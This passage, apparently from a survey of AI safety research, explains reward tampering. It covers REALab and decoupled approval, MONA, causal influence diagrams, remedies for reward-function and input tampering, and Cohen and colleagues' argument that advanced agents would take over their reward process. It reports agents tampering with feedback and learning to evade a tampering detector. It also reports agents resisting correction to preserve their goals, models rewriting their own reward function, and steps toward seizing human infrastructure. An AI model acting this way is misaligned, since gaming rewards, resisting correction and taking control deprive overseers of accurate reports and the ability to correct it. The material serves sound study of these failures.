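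Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned, and an ordinary learner leaned over and fell. The quantilisers beat ordinary learners on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when they kept the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

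Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimisation to be a worthwhile trade-off, because it restricts an agent's planning even where no restriction is needed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a narrower kind of caution to language models. A common way to improve a model's output is to generate many answers and keep the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The paper notes that this invites reward hacking if the scores are accurate only for typical answers, and it subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. Unlike a quantiliser, this method still picks the answer with the highest score after the penalty, but it needs a reliable measure of how unusual an answer is.

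### REALab

In most simulators, the reward reaches the learner through a channel that nothing in the simulation can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, replaces that channel with two blocks on the floor of the simulated world. The agent moves through three-dimensional rooms collecting apples, and its feedback is the distance between the blocks. At each step, a program sets the distance by moving one block, and the agent learns from whatever distance it then finds. If the agent pushes that block, the next reading is wrong, but if it pushes the other, which marks the zero point, every later reading is wrong.

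An ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Moving a block changed the reading far more than any apple could, so this was the best policy by the reward it observed. It learned the behaviour by trial and error rather than planning it in advance.

Kumar and colleagues recommend REALab as a unit test, meaning that a design that tampers there should not be used in a real application, though one that passes may still tamper elsewhere. The agent can collect every apple without knowing that the blocks matter. When the blocks were too far away, agents never learned what moving them did, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An assistant that gets its feedback from the person it talks to would have no such separation between its task and its reward process. REALab also leaves the agent's own program outside the simulated world, so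 it cannot test the kinds of self-modification that Orseau and Ring studied.

### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a method related to decoupled feedback. A supervisor gives approval rather than a reward for what has just happened. Approval is a score for how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term effects. Because the score already accounts for the future, the agent can be myopic (γ = 0) and prefer the action with the highest approval.

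Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. If pushing a block immediately raises the score, the agent learns to push blocks. In decoupled approval, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out action *a* and asks the supervisor about action *k*. It uses the answer only to adjust how likely it is to choose *k* in future.

Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for picking an apple and 0 for pushing a block, and pushing a block adds 10 to whatever score comes back. An agent that asks about the action it takes observes 1 for apples and 10 for blocks, so it learns to push blocks. Now suppose it draws the two actions separately and pushes a block half the time. A question about apples comes back as 1 or 11, and a question about blocks as 0 or 10, with the same odds. The averages are 6 and 5, so it learns to pick apples. For a policy with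 adjustable parameters θ, the general argument is one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here *f* is the supervisor's approval, *c*~*s*′~ is the amount tampering adds in the state *s*′ that follows *a*, and the gradient ∇ is the change in θ that makes *k* more likely. The gradient averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and so does the contribution of *c*~*s*′~, because it depends on *a* and not on *k*.

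The version for Q-learning needs a further correction. In periods of training when the agent mostly pushes blocks, it also mostly asks about pushing blocks, so those questions coincide with inflated scores even though neither causes the other. In a test with two actions, the corrected method consistently favoured the right action in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

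In the main experiment, each small apple was worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
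| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from myopic approval, and decoupling accounts for the rest. The approval agents tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass a block, but did not seek one out. The best decoupled agent's 6 per cent tampering rate equals that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so its tampering is probably accidental. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

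The other tests gave mixed results. On a second REALab task, every approval agent tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling, probably because the simulated supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering. Another test used 1,000 small random worlds, built so that tampering added the same amount whatever the agent asked about. Decoupled approval came within 20 per cent of the supervisor's own return in all of them, while plain approval did so in 35 per cent.

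That built-in condition is the main weakness of the theory. The condition fails if taking an action can raise the score the supervisor gives when asked about that same action. For example, a greenhouse agent that persuaded the grower that flattery is good gardening would get more approval for flattery but not for watering. Uesato and colleagues think the condition is too strong for many real settings, and suspect that it doesn't strictly hold in REALab either. Their supervisor was also a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human would have to judge actions that never took place.

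Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, points out that the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. When the agent asks about rewriting the file that holds its scores, the supervisor only has to see that this would not help with the task. Shah objects, however, that the method works by not reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it. REALab undoes the damage at the end of each episode, but if a single act can permanently rewrite the reward program, declining to reinforce it comes too late, unless the agent can foresee the result by reasoning and so never tries it.

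### Approval and observed reward in language models

*MONA* (2025) applies the approval half of this design to language-model agents. Training rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, and does not adjust that reward for what happens later. The agent therefore has no reason to learn early steps whose only use is to set up a reward hack that the overseer does not understand. *MONA* does not prevent single-step hacks, which it leaves to other methods. REALab's approval agents had a similar limitation, since they still moved a block when one was within reach.

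Researchers still compare observed reward with intended reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a 2017 set of grid worlds into text and gave them to language models. In the tomato world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and an intended reward of 3.4. The prompts did not mention any goal or reward, so the gap is not evidence that the model was trying to raise its score. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, which rose while the intended reward failed to improve and sometimes fell. They attribute the failure to models settling on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one, and found that encouraging exploration did not fix it. The 2017 analysis gives another reason to expect exploration not to help when the corrupt state has the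 highest observed reward, because a more thorough search would only lead an ordinary learner to that state sooner.

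## Causal diagrams of when tampering pays

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can change how its reward is corrupted. Isolating or encrypting the reward process might keep an agent out for a while, but they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences. They instead draw the agent's decisions as a graph to look for designs under which it has nothing to gain by tampering.

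### Paths from a decision to a reward

A causal influence diagram shows each of the agent's decisions as a square, each quantity the agent maximises as a diamond, and everything else as a circle. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time gets a separate node for each step.

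In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, which rewards diamonds in the goal area and penalises rocks, the agent's first action *A*~1~ affects the next state *S*~2~, which determines the reward *R*~2~ and also affects the state after it:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

In the paper's sense, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward signal. Causes act only along the diagram's arrows, so influencing *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. A diamond's position lies on such a path. If the floor changed colour wherever the agent walked, and the colour affected nothing else, no path would lead from the colour to a reward, and the agent would have no reason to change it.

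A second rule applies when every path from *X* to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions. In that case, the agent's only possible reason to influence *X* is to make *X* more informative, as it might by wiping its camera lens.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the criterion exact, using the example of a program that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. To isolate the effect through opinions, they keep the usual posts but give the user the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the number of clicks can change, the program can influence clicks through opinions, which they call an instrumental control incentive. They prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, such an incentive is possible for a variable exactly when a directed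 path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

The theorem shows only that the incentive is possible. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, if the reward program in the gridworld already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by editing it, even though the diagram would still have a path from the agent's actions through the program to its reward.

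Even when a causal diagram rules out a goal, that conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one thing does not directly affect another. If a designer forgets that the agent can reach the computer holding the reward program, the diagram will wrongly rule out tampering with that program as a goal.

*MONA*, the 2025 training method that combines short-sighted reward with an overseer's approval, relies on the same criterion. For an ordinary learner, paths run from each action through every later state and reward. Under *MONA*, the paths run only through the next state, its reward, and the overseer's approval. The theorem states that the agent has an incentive to control these three things, but a graph can't show that. The proof does show that the agent has no incentive to control anything later. Because approval is one of the three, the diagram doesn't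 rule out an incentive to influence the overseer within a single step.

### A reward function the agent can edit

To study reward-function tampering, Everitt and colleagues put the reward function inside the grid. One number sets the value of each diamond in the goal area, and another sets the value of each rock. Each number is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on its tile. The numbers start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, which is the reverse of what was intended. When the agent visits the user's tile, both numbers are set to their intended values.

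| In the goal area | Initial reward function | After the user's correction | After tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With Θ~*t*~ for the reward function at step *t*, the diagram now has a path that bypasses the rocks and diamonds altogether:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

An ordinary reinforcement learner with an optimal policy uses it. It sets both numbers to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

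These moves count as tampering because the designer was relying on the agent not to walk round the user or step on the number tiles. The movement rules don't make them tampering, and if the designer had described the same grid as a game in which some squares change the price of rocks, the same moves would be skilful play. We can ask whether an agent is tampering only after someone has specified which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to be right.

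### Judging the future by the present reward function

The first remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. When the agent plans at step *k*, it scores the futures it imagines with the reward function it has at that moment, and not with whichever one will be in place later:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

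Θ~*k*~ is already settled by step *k*, so no action can change it. However, the agent must be able to work out what reward the function would give in any imagined state, so receiving a number at each step is not enough.

The agent's later actions are a complication because they will serve whatever reward function is installed by then. For example, the agent might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then clear them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent, called the realistic agent in the 2016 self-modification results, plans for its own later change of goal. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep pursuing its present goal.

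A small example with invented step counts shows how the agents differ. Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. The agent has ten steps left in which to score if it takes the short route past the user, eight if it walks around the user, and seven if it walks around the user and flips the diamond number.

| Plan | Reward signal | Initial function, change of goal foreseen | Initial function, change of goal ignored | Intended reward |
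|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go past the user | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk round the user | 8 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| Walk round and flip the diamond number | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The ordinary learner maximises the reward signal, so it tampers. The TI-considering agent predicts that a corrected successor would collect diamonds, which its current reward function penalises, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to collect rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the shortest route. There the user corrects it, which it did not expect, and it collects diamonds from then on. Everitt and colleagues report the same three behaviours for optimal agents in their gridworld.

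The TI-ignoring agent did well partly because of the layout. The user's tile lies on the shortest way out of the agent's starting corner. This agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user had stood out of the way.

In the TI-considering agent's diagram, the path that matters runs through its own next action:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

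Here *R*~3~ is the reward that the first reward function would assign. The agent can change what it does next by changing Θ~2~. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is then to preserve it. This result depends on three assumptions, each shown in the diagram by missing arrows.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the function, because an agent might then rewrite its goal to convince a potential partner that it will cooperate. The second assumption is that the reward function is uninformative about how the world will change. If the user's reaction to an edited reward function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might edit the function just to see the reaction. The third assumption is that rewards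 depend only on states of the world, and not on which reward function is in place at the time. The TI-ignoring agent needs only the first and third assumptions to have no instrumental goal to influence its reward function in either direction.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions will often hold only partly. The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental damage, while the TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it, so which one a designer should prefer depends on whether accidents or mistaken goals are the greater worry. A designer may also get one version unintentionally through the choice of learning algorithm. Q-learning, which values each action by assuming that the best-looking actions will follow, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

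Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment on a related grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The reward function correctly rewarded diamonds at first, but the agent could push a word that determined which object earned reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Rocks outnumbered diamonds, and an ordinary learner soon learned to push the word so that it could collect rocks for reward. A second agent separately estimated how many rocks and how many diamonds it could bring to the goal area, and followed whichever estimate the current reward function called for. It left the word alone, earning less observed reward than the ordinary learner but doing much better at collecting diamonds. The method needs query access to the reward function, which the researchers provided by telling the agent how to read the word. An agent whose reward comes from a person's judgement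 has no such text to read.

Opryshko and colleagues tested their screening method on several tasks, including a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. Their agent has to learn its reward function from experience. In one variant, they froze the learned reward function after the initial training and removed the screening. This variant, which is close to current-reward-function optimisation with a learned function, matched an agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks, but its performance collapsed where the learned function contained errors.

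Another of their tests compared the agent's policy before and after each single update. This check did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because by the time the behaviour changed, the agent's own estimates already favoured the hack, and it was no longer judging the change from its earlier standpoint. The full method therefore looks many updates ahead. An agent that can query a fixed function avoids this problem, but a network that learns what is valuable while it acts is not automatically protected.

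### Learning the intended reward

A current-reward-function agent pursues whatever goal is installed, even if it is the wrong one. A direct learning agent instead tries to maximise the intended reward. It never observes the intended reward function, so it treats what the user provides as evidence about that function, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from any action to the intended reward function, so the agent cannot tamper with it.

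The agent could still tamper with the user's data. But if the same three assumptions hold for those data, every path from them to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. By the second rule, the agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative about the intended reward.

Suppose such an agent initially believes that the user wants rocks with probability 0.6 and diamonds with probability 0.4. Collecting rocks on a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step on average, compared with 1 per step if the agent knows what the user wants, so visiting the user is worthwhile even if it takes half the episode. Flipping a number tile would be pointless, because the agent would know that it had caused the new reading. In the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues find that if the agent knows the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible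 and then does the right task.

Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that proviso. The designer has to specify how the data depend on the intended reward, as with the error rates in value reinforcement learning. Designers commonly assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the intended goal. Data the agent has interfered with may not fit that assumption, and an agent with the wrong assumption may also treat a valid correction as uninformative. The incentive to gather information can itself cause harm, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

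With a counterfactual reward function, the designer does not have to specify how data relate to the intended reward. The designer chooses a safe policy in advance, and the agent maximises the reward function it predicts would have resulted had it followed that policy from the start. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward function favouring diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Walking round the user or stepping on a number tile would not change what would have happened under the safe policy.

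Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate the idea in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people who wear one. Half the guests are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two-thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 unit of reward each time it asks for identification. Staff check one guest in a hundred, correct any wristband mistake and deduct 1 unit from the robot's reward for it. The robot gains 1 unit for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it sells to someone without one.

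If the robot refuses a wristband to a guest who looks underage, its expected reward is 0. If it gives the guest one, it will probably sell a drink, and the small risk of a check reduces the expected reward only to about 0.99. It therefore gives everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke change the reward so that a sale counts as good if the guest *would have had* a wristband under a policy of always asking for identification. Handing out wristbands no longer affects whether a sale counts as good. A sale to a young-looking guest now has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the robot refuses both the wristband and the drink.

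The method only removes the robot's reason to rig the wristbands. The robot still makes honest mistakes, since a third of the guests who look old enough are underage and the information isn't worth the trouble of asking them. The method also assumes that the robot knows the true model of its world. Everitt and colleagues relax this assumption, requiring only that the agent can learn how corrections come about and that corrections work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one.

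A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial fix that also works for direct learning. The agent can be TI-ignoring about its own learning process, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that simply returns the current reward function, making the agent an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

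All these designs assume a single intended task that stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead considers an AI whose actions can change what the person wants, and compares eight possible objectives for it. Each objective either can permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. Assuming no arrow into the intended reward function is reasonable for a user who wants diamonds in a grid, but much less so for the recommender whose posts shape its users' opinions.

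### Fake diamonds on the lens

Protecting the reward function does not protect the information it receives. In the paper's third gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to the camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

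The highest reward comes from covering all four tiles of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. With Θ^O^ for the relationship between the world and the picture, the path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

In this grid, the agent and the reward function share one camera, which partly deters tampering. The agent needs the camera's images to decide what to do next, and each faked image hides real information from it. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one without losing anything. Designers may want an independent sensor for checking an agent's work, but by this analysis, using one strengthens the agent's net incentive to tamper with that sensor.

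One remedy is a history-based reward function, which scores the whole record of actions and observations, as Dewey proposed. That record shows whether the agent has followed a given deterministic policy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding only that policy. In the gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent took one step up, took one step right and then stopped.

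They acknowledge that a designer who knew the right policy in that much detail would program it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success reached by many routes, and the theorem does not show how to write one. A history-based function also cannot prevent its own replacement, because it can no longer penalise anything once a new reward function is in place, so it has to be combined with one of the remedies for reward-function tampering.

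The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its sensory input. A planning agent can carry a belief state, a summary of its history that contains what it needs to predict future observations. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input. A fake diamond taped to the lens changes the camera image, but an agent that remembers taping it there need not change its belief about where the diamonds are.

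The way the agent encodes its beliefs can change, though. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. This is another case of time inconsistency, so a TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. That partly answers the worry that an agent with belief-based rewards would edit its own beliefs.

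Two further conditions are harder to guarantee. The reward function must interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can seek out states that the function scores wrongly. The belief states must also represent progress on the task. Training a model only to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they will sometimes affect those observations. The gridworld meets this condition because the view is accurate at first and the agent can later remove fakes that cover it. If fakes could never be removed, a model could predict every later observation without tracking what was behind them.

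### Cohen's two objections

Michael Cohen, who argues that advanced agents will intervene in the provision of their reward, criticises this work in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He thinks reward-function tampering is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model. If such an agent knows its reward function, it doesn't need to learn a model of it. Without that model, it cannot model the reward function as changeable, so it will not try to change it. He makes an exception for model-free agents, which learn the value of actions directly and might treat the reward function as changeable without needing to.

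The planner Cohen describes is effectively the TI-ignoring agent, which does not need to predict future reward functions. His objection is right about that agent, and it makes the remedy look like the natural way to build a planner with a known reward function. But the ordinary learner in the gridworld does not know its reward function. It predicts the rewards it will receive, so its model should include anything that can change them. Cohen agrees that such an agent will consider how to manipulate the world to get reward, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the problem. His objection also leaves out the TI-considering agent, which knows its reward function but resists correction because it foresees what a different reward function would make it do.

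Language models trained by reinforcement learning mostly fall under Cohen's exception. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. A curriculum of this kind may never arise naturally, according to the review. The experiment still shows that a model can come to edit its reward function even if nobody built it to plan around that function.

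Cohen's second objection is that a current-reward-function agent would still have reason to tamper with its inputs, perhaps by creating other agents to arrange favourable observations. Everitt and colleagues agree, so they propose a separate remedy. Cohen argues that this remedy is unworkable in general because it requires a known environment, and so a perfect world model that someone would have to write by hand.

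The objection misreads the 2021 paper, which does not require this. Everitt and colleagues discuss predictive models that are trained and may continue to be trained, and they give the internal state of a recurrent neural network as an example of a belief state. They also say that in unknown environments, belief states will represent the task only "if observations sometimes reveal progress on the intended task".

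A related difficulty remains, because nobody knows in advance which variable in a learned world model stands for a diamond in the goal area. Someone who had written the model by hand would know, and could write the reward function in terms of that variable. Everitt and colleagues say only that belief states are interpretable in principle, because the relationship between the world and an agent's beliefs stays stable if the agent leaves its predictive model alone. The experiment by Opryshko and colleagues is some evidence for Cohen's worry in practice, since their method worked in the tomato world only with the model they supplied, which the bucket could not affect.

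Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to show that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee that the agent will report what it believes. Suppose people train the agent to answer whether there is a diamond in the goal area, and the lens is always clean during training. An agent that reports its belief about the diamond and an agent that reports what an observer would conclude from the picture will receive the same feedback, because their answers differ only when there is a fake on the lens.

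Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent capable enough to do well in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator. They assume, in the developers' favour, that the agent and developers divide the world into the same variables. The first result shows only a risk, and it leaves room for methods that look inside the agent or otherwise favour honest agents over imitators. Everitt and colleagues had left open whether designers could give an agent an incentive to keep its beliefs transparent, and the work by Friedl and colleagues rules out relying on behavioural feedback alone to do so.

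Cohen thinks much better of the counterfactual reward function. In the same essay, he says Everitt's version has no serious unsolved problem except how much computation it needs, and he considers it the most likely of three related proposals to work as intended.

### Diagrams for agents in use

Researchers have since applied the diagrams beyond reward tampering. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the same family of models and lists uses such as defining when an AI system is deceptive or manipulative and designing recommenders that do not polarise their users.

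In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw the diagrams themselves. Before acting, the agent diagrams its possible actions, the outside factors and its objectives. It then acts according to the diagram and revises it based on what happens. People can inspect and correct the diagram, but they still have to notice any arrow the agent has left out. Wrongly omitting an arrow is the most dangerous kind of mistake, because a diagram gives assurance only through its missing arrows.

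Applying the 2021 results to language models also requires some extrapolation, because the paper models agents that keep learning after deployment, while developers often collect data and train in separate phases. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form but leave the details to later work.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points to another gap in the causal analysis, which it calls descriptive because the analysis starts from a given graph and works out what an agent has reason to do. The paper instead installs incentives in running agents and measures whether their behaviour changes, on the principle that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. The same principle limits what a designer can conclude from the diagram of a TI-ignoring agent. The diagram rules out a reason to tamper for an agent that actually maximises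 the quantity in the diamond, but it assumes that training has produced such an agent.

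## The argument from two models of where reward comes from

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn from experience how reward reaches it, whereas a designer who draws a causal diagram already knows. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the agent's experience will fit two answers. They think a sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment to choose between them, and that the result would give it a reason to take control of the reward process.

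### A magic box and a camera

The thought experiment removes the usual worry that designers might reward the wrong thing. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures without error how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

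Michael Cohen explains the difficulty in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. On the distal model, reward equals the number the box displays, while on the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. On other proximal models, reward equals a later signal, such as the one in the wire after the program has read the image. Cohen takes the terms from the "problem of distal content", a puzzle in philosophy about why a perception represents a distant object rather than a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the light reaching the eye.

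With *b*~*t*~ for the number on the box at step *t* and *c*~*t*~ for the number the camera sees, the two models are

$$\text{distal: } r_t=b_t \qquad\qquad \text{proximal: } r_t=c_t$$

While nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are equal and both models predict every reward perfectly. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change their relative probability. For any such history *h*,

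$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid h)}{P(\text{distal}\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

If the agent starts out giving the proximal model a probability of 1 per cent, it will still give it 1 per cent after a thousand years of honest work. But the agent's best action depends on which model is right. It can get more reward only by improving the world if the distal model is right, but if the proximal model is right, it can also get more by holding up a card with a 1 on it.

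The same ambiguity arises in the greenhouse, where the grower's judgement stands in for the box and the keyboard for the camera.

### A piece of paper in front of the lens

Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent slides a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The program reads the paper, so the agent receives 0.9. Cohen and Hutter point out in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent will now remember a reward that matched the number the camera captured and not the number on the box, so it can no longer believe that its rewards always match the box.

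This result is guaranteed because the designers built the system so that reward passes through the camera. Whenever the two numbers differ, the reward matches the one the camera records. The agent could keep the distal model by adding an exception for pieces of paper, but the amended model would predict the same rewards as the proximal one and lead to the same actions.

The paper's abstract says that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the operators. On the journal's site, Cohen and colleagues go further and write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning that it can never tell the reward from whatever the reward reports. The test can still settle what the reward signal follows, which is all an agent built to maximise the signal needs to know, but it does not reveal what the operators meant the signal to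 report.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that designers could put paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which also fits the new data. This change makes the proximal model more complicated without affecting the distal model. Cohen thinks that enough such changes might make an agent disregard the proximal model from the start, and would like to see researchers try.

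An agent might also reach the proximal model by reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Cohen co-wrote, describes an agent that never had a chance to tamper during training. Later it learns how reinforcement learning works and notices that each of its past successes put a high value in a certain memory location. The paper calls the proximal model the uniquely correct way to generalise, but the training data alone do not support that claim, since both models fit them. The agent would also need to know enough about computers to predict what would happen if it changed the memory itself, and the paper accepts that this takes a high level of understanding.

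In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concedes that the 2022 argument should have stated separately that a test is possible. An agent that knows it no longer receives rewards cannot run one. Cohen argues that it should then maximise the average of the rewards the two models predict, weighted by the models' probabilities. If it is capable enough, it can get close to the maximum under both by keeping a 1 in front of the camera and making the world as good as possible. So an agent may intervene even without a test. The test matters because it removes the agent's remaining reason to care about the number on the box.

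### Six assumptions

Four assumptions lead to an agent that prefers to control its own reward:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. People can think of the proximal model, so the agent will too.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing what it could learn against the cost of learning it.
3. It does not have a strong initial bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
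4. A test between the two models costs little, whichever of them is right.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns reward. Researchers disagree about whether training produces agents that think about reward this way. The third assumption requires only that the agent take the proximal model seriously enough to investigate it, even if it finds the model unlikely. Whether this assumption holds depends on the setting, and Cohen expects it to fail for an agent that only plays chess.

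Two further assumptions lead from that preference to the loss of human control:

5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. The achievement in question is gaining enough power to secure the reward permanently.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that can be won. The game in question is the control of resources and infrastructure, and the opponents are people.

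If only the first four assumptions held, the agent would have a motive to take over the reward process but perhaps no way to keep control of it. It might then do its job indefinitely, because it would have no better option.

Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable enough to take over the world if it tried. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping to build something more capable, and sets no limit on how long that might take.

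### When a test is worth its cost

The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In Cohen's example, an agent that thinks one model is a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, clearly should not bother with a test. If the models are comparably plausible and the agent will be acting for a long time, a test that gives up little reward is worth running.

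A simple calculation, with figures invented here for illustration, shows where the line falls. Suppose honest service earns 0.8 a step. Testing the models costs one step's reward. If the proximal model is true, which the agent believes with probability *p*, it can then intervene and earn 1 a step. If not, it goes back to earning 0.8. Over a horizon of *m* steps,

$$\text{serve throughout: } 0.8\,m$$

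$$\text{test first: } (m-1)\big[p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.8\big]=(m-1)(0.8+0.2p)$$

Testing is worth more when (*m* − 1) · 0.2*p* is greater than 0.8, which gives

$$m>1+\frac{4}{p}$$

| Probability of the proximal model | Horizon beyond which a test pays |
|---|---|
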